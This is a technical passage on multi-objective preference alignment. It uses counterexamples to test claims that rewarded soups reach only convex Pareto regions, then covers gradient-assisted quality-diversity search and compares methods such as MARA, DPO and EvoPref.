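Rewarded soups reduce the number of training runs. A developer trains one model for each reward from the same starting point, then blends their weights in any proportion:

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{help}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{harm}}$$

Two training runs can therefore produce any number of models, although the blends still need testing. Guo and colleagues claim that this method reaches only convex regions of the Pareto front, where the front bulges outwards, and that EvoPref can also reach concave regions. They did not test the claim, and simple examples show that it isn't true in general.

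A model with one trainable weight $t$ between 0 and 1 might have a helpfulness score of $t^2$ and a harmlessness score of $(1-t)^2$. Raising $t$ always improves the first score and lowers the second, so every value of $t$ is on the front. The whole front between the two extremes is a dent below the straight line joining them. At $t = 0.5$, both scores are 0.25, compared with 0.5 at the line's midpoint. Maximising a weighted sum of the scores never selects this middle model, but blending the two extremes' values of $t$ in different proportions reaches it and every other point on the front.

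Interpolation can also miss points that a weighted sum would find. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and these scores:

$$f_{\mathrm{help}} = 10 - a^2 - 9b^2, \qquad f_{\mathrm{harm}} = 10 - 9(1-a)^2 - (1-b)^2$$

The most helpful model is at $(0, 0)$ and the most harmless at $(1, 1)$. Averaging their weights gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which scores 7.5 on both objectives. The model at $(0.9, 0.1)$ scores 9.1 on both, because the weight that most affects each objective is close to the best value for that objective. This front has no inward dents, and maximising an equally weighted sum finds that model. Interpolation misses it because the best compromises don't lie on the straight line between the two trained models.

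Dents may matter less for language models, because a developer can fill them on average by alternating between two adapters, as the NSGA-II examples showed. A single model could do the same if it were flexible enough to imitate each adapter half the time, although a small adapter may not be.

The archives could help test the claim. Guo and colleagues report some adapters that score about 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, and others that score about 0.72 and 0.95. On a straight line between those points, a helpfulness score of 0.80 corresponds to about 0.83 on harmlessness. Adapters on the front that fall below this line would be the ones to compare with a rewarded soup.

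### Gradients inside quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search can also use gradients to create new candidates. If $f$ is quality and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the descriptors, one such mutation is

$$\theta' = \theta + c_0 \nabla f(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \nabla b_j(\theta)$$

The coefficients $c_j$ are random or adapt during the search. A positive $c_0$ improves quality, and the others change behaviour in a chosen direction. The result then enters the archive only if it meets the ordinary MAP-Elites criterion. If one descriptor is the share of answers that suggest tea, this mutation can move an adapter that suggests coffee towards tea, whereas random noise in millions of weights would rarely do so.

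The descriptor doesn't need to be differentiable. If a classifier gives answer $y$ a value $b(y)$, such as 1 for tea and 0 for anything else, reinforcement learning can estimate the gradient of its average from samples:

$$\nabla b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The estimate uses the derivative of the language model's log-probability, which backpropagation can compute. But if no sample suggests tea, the estimate is zero, and the search would need either a prompt that asks for tea or a tea adapter already in the archive. CycleQD uses gradients more simply, to train three experts before the search begins.

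### How do these methods compare with evolution?

The table compares what each method varies or protects, what it needs to know about answers, and how many models it produces.

| Method | What it covers | Information needed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | answers, in proportion to preference | reward | 1 |
| MARA | good answers, equally | reward and threshold | 1 |
| Inverse probability scaling | kinds of answer | reward and a way to group answers | 1 |
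| DMPO | sampled answers | reward | 1 |
| Diversity-aware pairs or rewards | kinds of answer | quality and a measure of difference or rarity | 1 |
| D²-Align | requested image attributes | differentiable reward | 1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | groups | choices that reveal groups | 1 |
| Latent-variable rewards | individual users | several choices per person | 1, steerable |
| Rewarded soups | trade-offs | one reward per objective | one per reward, plus blends |
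| Multi-objective DPO | trade-offs | pairs and other rewards | one per balance, or 1 steerable |
| Gradient-assisted quality-diversity | cells of behaviour | quality and descriptors | many |
| EvoPref | trade-offs | three scores | over 100 |

Of the methods in the table, only D²-Align needs to differentiate the reward itself, so evolution's ability to use scores without derivatives is a smaller advantage than it seems.

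Guo and colleagues report that EvoPref's memory use peaks at 24 gigabytes, compared with 40 for DPO, because EvoPref never runs backpropagation. Both fit on the 80-gigabyte processors they used, so the saving matters mainly to developers using processors with less memory. EvoPref also generates 409,600 answers to test 1,600 adapters on 256 prompts each, not counting the honesty questions. The same number of answers would give each of 32 gradient-trained adapters 800 groups of 16 to learn from, although the updates would take extra time.

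Studies have rarely compared the gradient methods with each other, let alone with an evolved population. Separate studies tested MARA and inverse probability scaling on the same molecule-design task, against the same existing method as a baseline. MARA found 6,834 good molecules to the baseline's 6,569, a gain of 4%, and inverse probability scaling found 7,371 to the baseline's 5,695, a gain of 29%. But the baseline found 15% more good molecules in the MARA study than in the other, so the two gains don't show which method is better.

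HypoSpace would suit a direct comparison because its lists of valid answers don't depend on a choice of clusters or grid. Each method could return one model or many, as long as all methods drew the same total number of answers. An archive of adapters would then get credit for its size only if its members found valid answers that repeated samples from a single model missed.
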